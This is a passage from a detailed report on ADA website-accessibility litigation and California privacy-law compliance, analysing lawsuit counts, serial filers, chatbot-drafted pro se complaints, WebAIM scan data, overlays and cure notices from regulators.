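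The two federal counts for 2025 are close, both nationally and in Florida, the one state where they can be compared. UsableNet's monthly figures for Florida add up to 977, and the law firm counted 961. The counts for 2024 differ much more. UsableNet reports that federal filings fell slightly in 2025, so its 2024 figure must have been above 3,195, at least 740 more than the law firm found. If UsableNet is right, most of the 27% rise in the law firm's count comes from cases that its keyword search missed in 2024. The estimate of a little over 3,000 federal suits a year is therefore more reliable than the increase.

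In California the gap is much larger. Vu and colleagues found four federal website suits there in 2025, while UsableNet's monthly figures, which include state courts, total 226. The commission received 645 demand letters that year. Even if all of them concerned websites, the other 462 of the 1,107 documents would be court complaints, twice as many as UsableNet found. The commission's register is incomplete too. Lawyers sent it 419 federal complaints in 2025, while the law firm counted 3,252 federal Title III suits in California over barriers of all kinds. Either many lawyers ignore the duty to report or it doesn't cover many of their cases.

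Data for 2026 are incomplete. Vu and colleagues counted 5,006 federal Title III suits in the first half of the year, 9% more than in the first half of 2025, but they have not yet separated out the website cases. Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post by another accessibility vendor, uses UsableNet's data to project more than 6,000 website suits for the year. UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) shows 444 website suits for March, a pace of about 5,300 a year. Vendors gain customers when companies fear lawsuits, so their projections are worth checking against court records.

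### Who files them

Critics who call these suits an industry rely heavily on Perry and Liegel's numbers. Their report was published by the Institute for Legal Reform, the Chamber of Commerce affiliate that asked states for cure rights in privacy law, and recommends a notice-and-cure rule for the ADA as well. Their law firm also represented the Chamber in a Supreme Court brief supporting a hotel that a serial plaintiff had sued. Using Lex Machina, a commercial database of federal cases, they counted 103,172 ADA cases between January 2009 and April 2023, excluding employment claims. The total doesn't separate website cases from cases about physical barriers such as steps and narrow doors.

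Perry and Liegel attribute more than 80% of those cases to "high-volume plaintiffs", which they define as anyone who files at least eight in a year. That threshold is low enough to include a wheelchair user who sues one shop every six weeks as well as people who sue almost daily. Their figures for law firms are more informative. Eighteen firms filed 44% of the cases, and one of them, Potter Handy in California, filed 13,340.

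High-volume plaintiffs also account for nearly all of the growth. Their filings rose from 2,367 in 2013 to 10,956 in 2021, while everyone else's rose from 1,168 to 1,342. (The report calls the overall rise a 349% increase, and Koya (2026) repeats the figure in a law review article. The number of cases grew about three and a half times, which is an increase of 248%.)

Opponents of private suits predicted this concentration, but so did Bagenstos, who blamed the limits on remedies. Concentration alone can't show whether the claims are false, and on that question Perry and Liegel offer individual examples, not a representative sample of cases. In the most striking example, Los Angeles and San Francisco prosecutors alleged in a lawsuit that Potter Handy had sued a Chinese restaurant over its outdoor tables when the restaurant had no outdoor dining. A judge dismissed the prosecutors' case without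 deciding whether the allegation was true, because California law shields what lawyers do in litigation, and the prosecutors appealed.

In *High-Frequency Litigation*, published in 2025 while she was a law student at Columbia, McBain read complaints to answer the critics. She took the three most frequent filers of 2019 in each of the federal courts for the Los Angeles, Miami and Manhattan areas and drew five complaints by each at random, 45 in all. Twenty concerned websites. Each of the nine filers had brought at least 70 cases that year. The three in Miami accounted for more than 46% of that court's Title III cases, compared with 34% for the three in Los Angeles and 13% for those in Manhattan.

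McBain used software to mark every change between each filer's complaints, then set aside trivial ones such as names and addresses. On average, eleven changes to the factual allegations remained, and each complaint had about three allegations that the filer's others lacked. The legal claims and the descriptions of the plaintiff's disability were identical. McBain concluded that frequent filers tailor their complaints to the harm they encountered. But three of the nine filers made no substantial changes, and comparing the wording can't show whether anyone tried to use the website. A lawyer could tailor a complaint from an automated scan, and an honest plaintiff who kept encountering the same defect would write much the same complaint each time.

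Every plaintiff in the sample asked for an injunction and legal fees. All the plaintiffs in California and New York added state claims that could bring damages, but only a third in Florida did. About two-thirds of the sampled cases in Los Angeles and Miami settled. McBain gives 78% for Manhattan, which isn't possible with all fifteen cases, so she may have left some out. Most settlements came within two months in Miami and within two to four months in the other two courts. Plaintiffs filed almost 6,500 Title III cases in the three courts in 2019, of which fourteen went to trial, and each side won seven.

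Because so few cases go to trial, the dockets contain hardly any decisions about whether a website was inaccessible. They do suggest that website suits come from even fewer people than ADA suits in general. UsableNet's *2023 Year End Report* attributes all of that year's more than 3,000 federal website cases to 51 plaintiffs and 38 law firms. That figure comes from a vendor, but Vu and colleagues found a similar concentration when they checked the Missouri dockets. One plaintiff, represented by one law firm, brought all 121 website suits filed there in 2024 and 2025.

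### Where the lawsuits go when judges get stricter

Filers this specialised can move quickly. The figures below, all from Vu and colleagues, are for federal website suits.

| Year | All states | New York | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,895 | 2,074 | 185 | 360 |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 2,560 | 310 | 126 |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 2,152 | 385 | 30 |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 1,564 | 470 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 1,021 | 961 | 4 |

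Federal website cases in California almost disappeared after appeals courts there held that the ADA doesn't cover online-only businesses. Most federal trial judges in New York hold that it does, but they have become more sceptical that plaintiffs have standing. A plaintiff who wants an injunction has to show that she meant to use the website and would return to it, which is hard to believe when she has sued dozens of shops.

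In *Fernandez v. Cuddle Clones*, Judge Jeanette Vargas ordered an inquiry into the plaintiff's intentions without a request from the defendant. The plaintiff had filed more than 57 website suits. In 22 of them, she said she had tried to buy products ranging from vitamins to a solar generator, all within four days. In this case she said she had wanted a pet toy, but the company sells only expensive plush replicas of its customers' pets.

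New York's federal website cases fell by 60% between 2022 and 2025, but the national total fell by only 4%. Florida's cases tripled over the same period, and Illinois, where some New York firms now file, had 585 in 2025. One firm, Equal Access Law Group, filed 336 of the 505 Title III suits in Illinois's federal courts in the first half of 2026. Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the firm has filed more than 1,000 similar federal suits since August 2024.

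Other plaintiffs stayed in New York but sued in state court, where standing is easier to show. UsableNet's monthly figures for 2025 add up to 2,742 suits in New York's state and federal courts. Subtracting the 1,021 federal cases the law firm counted leaves about 1,700 in state court. New York's federal judges more than halved the filings in their own courts, but mostly by driving plaintiffs to sue elsewhere.

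California's suits over physical barriers also moved from state to federal court and back. In 2012 and 2015 the legislature made it harder and more expensive to bring many such cases in state court, and between 2013 and 2021 the number of federal cases that lawyers reported to the state commission tripled, according to Perry and Liegel. Federal judges then began refusing to hear the state claims that carry the $4,000, and by 2025 state courts had 89% of the complaints reported to the commission. Still, Vu and colleagues counted 2,426 federal Title III suits in California in the first half of 2026, up from 1,735 a year earlier.

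The Supreme Court could have settled part of the standing question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Deborah Laufer had sued hundreds of hotels because their websites left out federally required information about accessible rooms, although she had no plan to stay in them. Federal appeals courts had split three to three on whether people like her could sue. A federal court in Maryland then suspended her lawyer for lying in fee requests and settlement talks. He had demanded $10,000 in fees per case while using boilerplate complaints. Laufer dropped her claims, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot because there was no longer a live dispute.

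Justice Thomas alone would have gone on to rule against Laufer because, in his view, the ADA bans discrimination and creates no right to information. His reasoning matters for disclosure rules generally. A chatbot user who never received a notice would also be suing over missing information, but she would have a stronger answer to his objection than Laufer did because a law such as SB 243 expressly entitles her to the notice.

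A defendant can also end a case by showing that it has nothing left to fix. In *Jones v. Moscot* (March 2026), a blind plaintiff sued a seller of sunglasses that had worked with an accessibility consultant since 2023. According to the newsletter article *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), the company had the consultant investigate every barrier alleged in the complaint. The consultant found one minor defect, the company fixed it, and Judge Paul Oetken dismissed the case as moot. The ruling rewards continuing maintenance, which is what a legislator would want from a cure. It may have limited value as precedent because the plaintiff offered no evidence and could still amend his complaint or sue in state court.

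### Complaints written with AI

More people are also suing without a lawyer. Vu (2025) found 1,867 such federal Title III suits in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 1,774 in all of 2024, a 40% rise in the monthly average. These counts include suits over physical barriers as well as websites. Vu attributes the rise to chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the filings cite cases that don't exist and arrive faster than anyone could type them.

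That is an inference from her clients' cases, and the sample from her firm is small. Koya reports that Vu's team of five partners handled at least four cases against AI-assisted plaintiffs between mid-2025 and March 2026. But the rise isn't confined to disability law, which makes a general cause more likely. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, cites a 49% increase in employment suits filed without lawyers in 2025.

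Plaintiffs without lawyers face different incentives from the specialist firms. They have no lawyer's fee to recover, so the ADA alone offers them only an injunction, and any money has to come from state law or a settlement. Drafting costs them almost nothing, while the company must still pay lawyers to respond. Vu told Bloomberg Law that her team was getting replies to its filings "within an hour", according to Seyfarth's *Minh Vu Discusses the Rise of AI‑Driven Pro Se Litigation* (2026).

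American courts have fined at least 24 people without lawyers over their use of AI since mid-2023, according to a count Koya cites. Bagenstos thought the effort of learning the rules kept ADA cases among a few lawyers. If chatbots remove that effort, the specialist firms' share of cases should shrink, though it is too early to see that in the annual counts.

### What happens after a settlement

Settlements are usually confidential, so the published sums are rough. The prosecutors who sued Potter Handy assumed an average of $10,000. Perry and Liegel think that is low, because a business that fights can face $50,000 or $100,000 in legal fees for both sides. Koya gives a range of $10,000 to $25,000, taken from an accessibility consultancy's blog. These figures still support the settlement model's assumption that settling is cheaper than fighting.

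Some larger claims are implausible. Perry and Liegel quote a congressman's estimate that ADA abuse has cost California $4.3 billion. At $10,000 each, that would take 430,000 settlements, but Perry and Liegel counted about 40,000 federal ADA cases in the state over fourteen years. State cases, demand letters and defence costs would account for some of this tenfold difference, but hardly all of it.

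None of these docket studies checked whether businesses made repairs after settling. McBain left out settlement terms and supposed that plaintiffs who ask for injunctions probably negotiate for repairs. Perry and Liegel argue that fees have replaced access as the goal, but they don't count repairs either. Rhodes, citing a *Wall Street Journal* podcast, reports that some plaintiffs, such as the National Federation of the Blind, drop a suit once the business agrees to make changes, while others settle without requiring any.

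According to Vu and colleagues, the Justice Department objected to a proposed class settlement over a website because the promised changes would not meaningfully improve access and too much of the money would go to the lawyers. The department also audited the website set up to administer the settlement and concluded that blind people could not fully use that one either.

California comes closest to routinely checking whether businesses remove the alleged barriers. Lawyers must report this to the state commission within five days of a judgment, settlement or dismissal, according to UserWay, a vendor of accessibility software. But these reports come from lawyers who have just closed the case, and the commission learns of only a fraction of the federal suits. Its register is more useful for showing how much happens before any lawsuit. The commission received 806 demand letters in 2024 and 645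 in 2025, and these would not appear on a court docket if the business paid.

Repeat lawsuits are indirect evidence of whether companies fix their websites. UsableNet counted 1,427 suits in 2025 against companies that had been sued before. It reports this as 45% of federal filings, up from about 25% two years earlier, but doesn't make clear whether the 1,427 include state cases. As a share of all 5,114 suits, they would be only 28%. A second suit doesn't prove that the first defect is still there, because UsableNet notes that it often concerns a mobile app or a sister brand. The share of repeat suits would also tend to rise every year even if companies repaired their sites, because the number of previously sued companies keeps growing.

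The size of that pool gives a rough estimate of the risk. The law firm's annual counts add up to about 19,200 federal website suits from 2017 to 2024. If each had targeted a different company, 1,427 repeat suits would mean that about one in thirteen of those companies was sued again in 2025. If a third of the earlier suits were themselves repeats, it would be one in nine. Including companies sued only in state courts would lower the risk. At these rates, the small shop in the settlement model would wait more than twenty years for the 2.5 further lawsuits that would justify a repair, so settling and changing nothing would usually be cheaper.

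Some companies buy an accessibility widget, a cheaper add-on that is supposed to correct a site's defects without changes to its underlying code. UsableNet's monthly figures for 2025 include 1,416 suits against companies that already had a widget, about 28% of the total, compared with 20% in 2023. UsableNet sells a competing service, and the 28% figure would show that widgets fail to deter lawsuits only if fewer than 28% of comparable websites used them.

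Three small businesses sued the widget maker accessiBe after they installed its product, relied on its promise of full compliance, and were sued anyway. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their claims but let them pursue the one for breach of contract. In 2025 the company had paid $1 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint and agreed to stop claiming that its widget could make any website meet WCAG.

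A proper repair might pay for itself for a large retailer, although it would cost far more than $25,000 on a site that size. According to UsableNet, 36% of the 500 biggest online retailers received at least one suit in 2025, and at that rate a retailer would face 2.5 suits in about seven years. But companies with less than $25 million in annual revenue received 64% of the year's lawsuits, and most of them have much less reason to expect another suit.

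## What website scans show about lasting compliance

Court filings largely stop after a settlement, but anyone can still check whether the company's website has changed. Researchers do this with scanners, programs that load a page and test its code against a list of rules. WebAIM, a nonprofit that promotes web accessibility, scans a million home pages a year. University teams have scanned smaller samples for the opt-out links that California's privacy law requires. Scanners are good at detecting that something is missing, such as a label or a link, but much worse at testing whether it works.

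### What an accessibility scanner sees

WebAIM's scanner, WAVE, opens a home page, lets the page's scripts run and then looks for patterns that almost always break WCAG. Errors include images without text descriptions, form fields without labels, links without text, and text with too little contrast against its background.

WebAIM (2019) estimated that automated tools can detect only about 25% of possible WCAG failures. WAVE can detect a missing picture description but not a wrong one, such as a blue handbag described as red. It also looks only at home pages, while the typical lawsuit is about buying something. Disability Scoop's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits Don't Create Lasting Change, Advocates Say* (2026) describes a suit by Judith Pelaez, who tried to order a birthday package from a gift company. She complained that the site had no "skip to content" link, that she couldn't tell which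 products she had selected, and that she couldn't open the shopping cart. A scan of the home page might have caught the first problem but would probably have missed the other two.

The pass rate is also a crude measure because it does not reflect how many errors a failing page has. A page with one line of low-contrast text in its footer fails, and so does the worst page WebAIM found in 2019, which had 26,680 errors. Fixing all but one of those errors would not change the pass rate.

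### A million home pages, 2019 to 2026

| Year | Home pages with a detectable WCAG failure | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 | 782 | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 | 864 | 7.0 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 | 887 | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 | 1,050 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 |
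| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 |

The figures from 2020 to 2025 come from the later annual reports: WebAIM (2021), WebAIM (2022), WebAIM (2023), WebAIM (2024) and WebAIM (2025). For 2026, WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) gives the errors per page, and Ott, in *This still not for everyone*, gives the failure rate. The number of elements comes from Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*. (Priority Pixels, a web agency, calls this a 22.5% rise in a single year. It is 14% above the 2025 figure and 22.5% above the 2024 one.)

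Errors per page fell by only 6% between 2019 and 2026, but the number of elements per page grew by 84%, so errors per element fell by about half. An element is any piece of a page's code, such as a heading, a picture or an invisible box used for layout.

WebAIM is right to distrust the per-element error rate. If a redesign adds 500 invisible boxes to a page with 50 errors among 1,000 elements, the rate drops from 5% to 3.3%, but a blind visitor still meets the same 50 obstacles.

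Pictures and form fields are a better test because visitors use them. In 2019 the average home page had 36.7 pictures, and 33.6% of them had no text description. By 2025 it had 58.6 pictures, and 18.5% had no description. The share of form fields without a proper label fell from 59% to 34%, though part of that drop may come from a looser definition, because in later reports a field's title also counts as a label. Developers had become much better at adding descriptions and labels, but pages had so many more pictures and fields that the number of undescribed pictures per page fell only from about 12 to 11, and the number of unlabelled fields stayed at about two.

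Changes in the sample partly explain the ups and downs since 2023. In 2024 WebAIM switched to a different list of popular sites and made WAVE's tests more thorough, and the average number of errors rose by 13.6%. The 2024 sample included 20,999 sites with Chinese .cn addresses, averaging 107.7 errors each, while the 2025 sample included only 4,506. Leaving .cn sites out of both years removes about a sixth of the improvement between 2024 and 2025.

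### Why a flat average doesn't show that lawsuits fail

Few of these million sites have ever been sued. If each of the roughly 5,100 suits filed in 2025 had targeted a different site in the sample, and every owner had then removed every error, the average would have dropped by about 0.3 errors per page. Doing the same for all 19,200 or so federal suits from 2017 to 2024 would have lowered it by about one. The average has moved by five to seven errors every year since 2023, so even perfect repairs by every defendant would not be noticeable in it.

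The average also can't show what would have happened without the lawsuits. Pages nearly doubled in size, and errors might have grown with them if nobody had feared a suit. But the flat average is evidence against the stronger claim that the threat of lawsuits has led most site owners to make their pages accessible.

Results by language are more informative than the overall average, which barely moved between 2021 and 2025. English-language pages, whose owners are the most likely to face an American lawsuit, went from 47.1 errors per page to 39.8, a drop of 7.3. German-language pages went from 56.7 to 50.4, a drop of 6.3, though few of their owners can have been worried about the ADA. The improvement in English-language pages is therefore weak evidence of deterrence.

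In WebAIM's data, the strongest evidence that lawsuits work comes from the food industry. Home pages in food and drink averaged 66.1 errors in 2020 and 46.8 a year later. That is a 29% drop, compared with 16% for all pages. WebAIM thought the wave of lawsuits in that sector might explain at least part of the drop. The pandemic might also explain some of it, since many restaurants moved their ordering online that year and may have rebuilt their sites to do so. The lead had mostly disappeared by 2025, when food sites averaged 50.4 errors, almost the same as other sites, although WebAIM had by then changed how it sorted sites into categories.

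Shopping sites, the most frequent targets of lawsuits, averaged 90.5 errors in 2020 and 71.2 in 2025. Retail Focus, a trade magazine, reports 71 for 2026, a year in which the overall average rose 10%. So shopping sites have improved more than the rest, but they still average the most errors.

WebAIM has also noticed that pages with few errors have been getting better while pages with many have been getting worse. This is roughly what the settlement model would predict if a minority of owners maintain their sites and the rest pay when sued, though owners could also differ for reasons unrelated to the law.

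### Sued sites compared with unsued ones

A direct test would compare scans of sued sites before and after the lawsuit with scans of similar sites that had not been sued, taken at the same times. Researchers have tried this with archived copies of the websites of AOL, Southwest Airlines, Priceline, the jewellery chain Claire's and Atlanta's transit authority. They compared each site with that of a similar organisation that had not been sued and with a random group of sites. The evidence that the lawsuit had worked was reasonably good for Southwest, Priceline and the transit authority, and weaker for AOL and Claire's.

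Five sites picked for convenience can't give a success rate, and all five belonged to large organisations, while most recent defendants are small. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for the thousands of companies sued since 2017. Such a study would not be very hard to do, because dockets name the defendants and WebAIM has published results for individual sites. Researchers would need comparison sites that started with as many errors, because sites with unusually many errors tend to improve even without a lawsuit.

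WebAIM's numbers could also improve faster than the experience of blind customers because of how plaintiffs' firms choose targets. According to UsableNet's *The Economics of ADA Website Claims*, which draws on an interview with the defence lawyer John Magliery, these firms look for errors that free tools such as WAVE can find in seconds. If so, a company that fears a lawsuit has reason to first fix whatever WAVE reports on its home page, and it can leave the checkout alone.

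People who work in the field disagree about the effect of lawsuits. The Economist's *An explosion of lawsuits is not making websites more accessible* reports that Jeffrey Gottlieb, a plaintiffs' lawyer, was unsure the suits had a broader deterrent effect. Jason Taylor of UsableNet thought they had improved accessibility significantly, but he suspected that large companies may find settling "cheap compared to doing it the right way".

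Chris Danielsen, a spokesman for the National Federation of the Blind, told Disability Scoop that the federation's settlements are public, set out the steps to compliance and include monitoring by the federation. He said its 2006 suit against Target had led to real changes, whereas a confidential settlement with a small business "really doesn't make the kind of change that we want". Pelaez's lawyer, Jason Marshall of Equal Access Law Group, which filed most of Illinois's recent cases, replied that businesses do tell him they will fix the problems. His settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they do. The accessibility consultant Groves argues in *Drive by demand letters and lawsuit threats do not help advance accessibility* that a settlement should at least require the owner to fix the site and keep it accessible.

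Keeping a website accessible is difficult even for an owner who wants to, because much of what appears on a page comes from other companies. *Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications* (2024) attributes at least one violation to advertisements on nearly 75% of the websites it covers, and notes that developers can't easily correct ads that change with each visitor. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports a similar effect from cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask permission to track visitors. After a visitor clicked "accept", scores from Google's testing tool Lighthouse fell on about half of the sites and rose on about 15%. Accepting loads additional content, some of which has errors. A scanner that never clicks the button would miss those errors, and a repaired page that passed inspection could later fail even if the company hadn't changed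 its code.

### Overlays

Accessibility overlays, which many sued companies had already installed, are the clearest example of a surface fix. The owner adds a short script that gives visitors a panel for changing settings such as colours and text size. Some overlays also try to insert missing labels and descriptions as the page loads. The site's own code stays the same, so the defects come back if the owner stops paying for the script. The Economist reports that overlays often interfere with the software that blind people already use.

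WebAIM's 2024 scan gives some idea of how accessible sites are without their overlays, because WebAIM disabled any overlay that would have altered WAVE's results. Sites with AudioEye averaged 36.9 errors, those with UserWay 42.9 and those with accessiBe 50.5. All three had fewer errors than the overall average of 56.8, but the average for English-language pages was 47.9. If most of accessiBe's customers have English-language sites, their underlying pages were slightly worse than their peers'. The lower averages for AudioEye and UserWay may only mean that owners who buy such products already cared more about accessibility.

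Overlay widgets don't prevent lawsuits either. UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024* counts 700 suits in 2023 against sites with a widget, about 15% of its total for the year, though its year-end figures put the share at 20%. For 2025, UsableNet puts the share at 28%, while Jensen's *Web Accessibility Lawsuits Doubled Since 2020* (2026) reports that more than a third of the businesses sued already had an accessibility tool. Jensen writes for AudioEye, and "accessibility tool" may cover more than widgets. The two vendors are competitors, but both report a large share.

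The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 settlement with accessiBe dealt only with how the company advertised its widget. That may protect future customers from a bad purchase, but it did not fix the websites already using the widget, whose owners are still liable under the ADA.

Many of those owners probably thought they had complied. A shop owner who can't read code has no easy way to tell a $25,000 repair from a script sold as doing the same job for far less. A cure period would not help much, because a shop that received a notice could install an overlay within sixty days and send the attorney general an invoice and the vendor's assurances as proof. Whether that counted as a cure would depend on whether anyone in the attorney general's office tested the site with a screen reader.

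### Opt-out links under California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people tell a company to stop selling their personal information and, since January 2023, to stop sharing it for advertising. Covered companies must normally put a link for this on their home page, with wording that the state prescribes. Individuals can't sue over a missing link. Public officials enforce the requirement, and until the end of 2022 they first had to give companies thirty days to cure a violation. The link is a useful contrast with website accessibility, where private plaintiffs do most of the enforcing and nobody has to give notice.

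O'Connor, Nurwono and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous*, manually checked the 500 most popular US websites in July 2020, the month enforcement began, and again from January 2021. In the first check, 163 sites neither offered an opt-out nor stated that they didn't sell data. By the second, the number of these apparent violations had fallen by two-thirds, to 55.

Most of the apparent gain in compliance came from companies adding a statement that they did not sell personal information. The number of sites with such a statement rose from 116 to 207, while the number offering an opt-out rose only from 207 to 228. Website scans can't show whether these statements are accurate. Some may have described an existing practice, but others may have been wrong, because O'Connor and colleagues found companies claiming that passing data to advertising trackers isn't a sale, contrary to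 the prevailing reading of the law.

Many sites had an opt-out but made it hard to use, either by sending visitors to a form or by making the opt-out button less prominent than the alternative. To measure the effect of such designs, O'Connor and colleagues built a news website and watched how 4,357 Californians used different versions of it. People who got only a link at the bottom of the page, which is all the law requires, opted out significantly less often than those who saw a banner. Forms and extra steps also reduced opt-outs, while a banner with a single opt-out button increased them.

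The researchers also used an automated crawler to scan the top 5,000 sites and found a correctly worded link on 21.7% of them, compared with 34.2% of the top 500. Smaller sites may be less compliant, but they are also more likely to be exempt, and the crawler couldn't tell which sites sold data.

Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, dealt with that problem by looking up each company's revenue and headquarters. They checked 1,016 popular websites twice a month from January to July 2023, searching both the page's code and the page as it appears on screen for phrases such as "Do Not Sell". When they checked one day's results by hand, they found only four mistakes. (One was a printer-supplies shop that had announced it did "not sell" a certain type of cartridge.)

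Of the 496 sites that the law very likely covered, 349, or 70%, had an opt-out link at some point in the seven months. The other 147 were not necessarily violators. When the researchers read their privacy policies that November, 43 said they didn't sell personal information, 37 offered an opt-out somewhere in the policy and 12 had added the link since. Another 52 had no policy or didn't mention opt-out rights in it, and the researchers couldn't check the remaining three. Roughly one in ten covered companies therefore seemed to be ignoring the duty almost four years after the law took effect. The 37 that offered an opt-out only in their policy had probably broken the rule on links too.

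Tran and colleagues inspected 428 of the existing links by hand and found that about 45% broke the state's rules on appearance. A third still used the pre-2023 wording, which did not mention sharing, and 46 lacked a required icon.

### Whether sites honour the choice

Tran and colleagues didn't test whether the links worked, and a site can display a link without accepting requests from the visitor. In their example, Walmart's site displayed a "Your Privacy Choices" link when viewed from Illinois, which has no comparable privacy law. A visitor who followed the link and chose Illinois was told that further requests were not available there.

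Global Privacy Control (GPC) is supposed to make the link unnecessary. A browser with GPC turned on sends every site a request not to sell or share the visitor's data. Brave and DuckDuckGo's browser send this signal automatically, while Chrome users have to install an extension. Under California's rules, a company may rely on the signal instead of a link if it processes opt-outs without disturbing the visitor and says so in its privacy policy.

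Tran and colleagues visited the sites with DuckDuckGo's browser in July 2023 and counted 239 of 911, about a quarter, as implementing GPC. Of these, 205 also had a link. They identified the 239 by looking for statements about the signal on the sites, so the figure is the share of sites that said they honoured it.

Testing whether a site actually honours GPC takes more work. The tester loads the site with the signal off, records which outside companies receive data and what privacy settings the site stores in the browser, then turns the signal on and compares. An earlier study by Zimmeck and others, which Tran and colleagues summarise, tested how sites responded and found that many ignored GPC. Another study, by Charatan and others, found that some sites dropped their opt-outs after the 2023 amendments, while more came to rely on GPC alone.

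Even a careful test of this kind detects only what passes through the browser. A company could stop its trackers and still sell its customer list from its own servers. As with a hiring program's rankings, an agency that can demand documents is much more likely to discover this.

### What changed, and how much of it enforcement explains

In both fields, companies improved most on what they could fix once for the whole site. The share of home pages that failed to declare their language, a problem that a single line of code can fix, fell from 33.1% in 2019 to 15.8% in 2025. The share with buttons that have no text, which developers can introduce every time they add a feature, rose from 25% to 29.6%. On privacy, companies added links and sentences to their sites fairly quickly, but there is much less evidence that they changed what they did with the data.

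The 95.9% failure rate after years of private lawsuits and the rapid fall in privacy violations under public enforcement don't show that public enforcement works better, because the duties are too different. A company can add a footer link in an afternoon, but it has to meet dozens of WCAG requirements again on every new page. WebAIM's figures for government websites are better evidence for public rules. Pages with .gov addresses averaged 30.5 errors in 2019 and 19.6 in 2025, far below the average for all sites, and federal agencies have to meet a fixed technical standard. Government sites also sell less and carry fewer adverts, so the standard may not be the only reason they have fewer errors.

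O'Connor and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of enforcement from other changes in late 2020, including the spread of standard compliance software. Tran and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the laws, because they viewed the same sites from four states whose privacy laws took effect at different times, and from Illinois as a comparison. In January 2023, when Virginia's privacy law took effect, almost 100 more sites showed a link to visitors from California than to visitors from Virginia, and by March the gap had mostly closed. The number of sites showing a link to visitors from Colorado rose sharply in the run-up to that state's law taking effect in July.

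Most companies didn't wait for a notice before complying in Virginia and Colorado, although both states gave them a right to cure at the time and the economic model implies that waiting carried no risk. But a company that already had a link for Californians could show it in another state at almost no cost, and 453 of the 581 sites with a link anywhere showed it even in Illinois. The model better fits the sites that held back, such as the 55 that still showed the link only in California and Virginia at the end of July, when Colorado's law had been in force for almost a month.

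## What regulators report about cure notices under privacy laws

The attorneys general of California, Connecticut and Oregon have published some information about what happened after they sent companies cure notices. A website scan can find a missing opt-out link but can't show whether the company was notified about it. All three states leave enforcement of such duties to public officials, and all three at first required the attorney general to send a cure notice and wait before suing. Their reports therefore show what a cure period does without private lawsuits.

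### California's first year of notices

The California AG's office sent its first notices on 1 July 2020, the day it could start enforcing the CCPA. Companies that did not cure a violation within thirty days risked penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional. In July 2021 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of notified companies had changed their practices within the thirty days. The other 25% either still had time left or were under investigation. "We're not seeing resistance, stiff-arming or foot-dragging," he said, as Duball reported in *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*.

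Among companies whose time had run out, the success rate was probably higher than 75%. Suppose the office had sent 80 notices, 60 companies had made changes and 12 of the other 20 were still within their thirty days. Then 60 of 68 companies, or 88%, had acted in time. Bonta said only that the office had sent "quite a few" notices, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate. They also can't tell how many of the 75% had fixed everything in the notice.

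On the same day, the office published 27 short case summaries without company names or dates. Hunton's *California Attorney General Issues Summary of CCPA Enforcement Actions* counts 14 that involved a deficient privacy policy and nine that involved a missing or faulty opt-out. Kelley Drye's *CCPA Update* reports that every company in the summaries cured the violation and none paid a penalty. The summaries show what the office accepted as a cure, but not how often cures succeed, because the office picked the examples.

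The California Attorney General mostly accepted new wording, links and request forms. Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples* reproduces all 27 of the office's case summaries, and in seven of them the company stated or confirmed that it did not sell personal information. O'Connor and colleagues saw this quick remedy spreading across popular websites at the time. Only three companies stopped selling data. A mobile game removed advertising software that had passed on the data of players as young as 13, a social network that advertised itself as pro-privacy removed all its third-party trackers, and an electronics retailer stopped sharing data with advertisers on terms that amounted to a sale.

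A classified-advertising site rewrote its privacy policy after receiving a notice, but the new version had so much legal jargon that an ordinary customer couldn't follow it. The office discovered this only because someone there read the new policy. It sent a second notice, and the site rewrote the policy again.

The statute was also unclear about what a cure had to do for people whose data a company had already sold. The office warned that a cure might require "more than just starting to comply with the law". Wyrick Robbins' *Worth the Wait* points out that, in practice, changes to future conduct seem to have been enough to close a case. One social media app answered its overdue requests, but none of the 27 summaries mentions a company retrieving data or telling the people affected.

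The California Attorney General's office later added thirteen more examples. Inside Privacy's *California's Office of the Attorney General Posts 13 New CCPA Investigations* describes one in which a technology platform blocked all third-party advertising cookies for visitors with a Californian internet address. This changed the underlying practice, but only for those visitors.

### Sephora

When Bonta announced the 75% figure, the cosmetics retailer Sephora was among the other 25%. The office had notified it on 25 June 2021, so it still had about a week to comply. *First California AG Enforcement Action Under CCPA* (Larose, 2022) summarises the state's complaint, which alleged that on 26 July Sephora still had not told customers that it sold their data, had not posted an opt-out link and was not processing Global Privacy Control signals.

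The case depended on what counts as a sale. Sephora let outside companies put tracking software on its website and app that showed them which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins a shopper had put in her basket. In return, Sephora could target its advertising better. The California Attorney General treated this exchange as a sale, and in August 2022 Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million, monitor how it handled opt-outs, keep a record of which companies received personal information, and report to the Attorney General every year for two years. Sephora told Courthouse News that its practices were "already in compliance", which may mean only that it had changed them by then.

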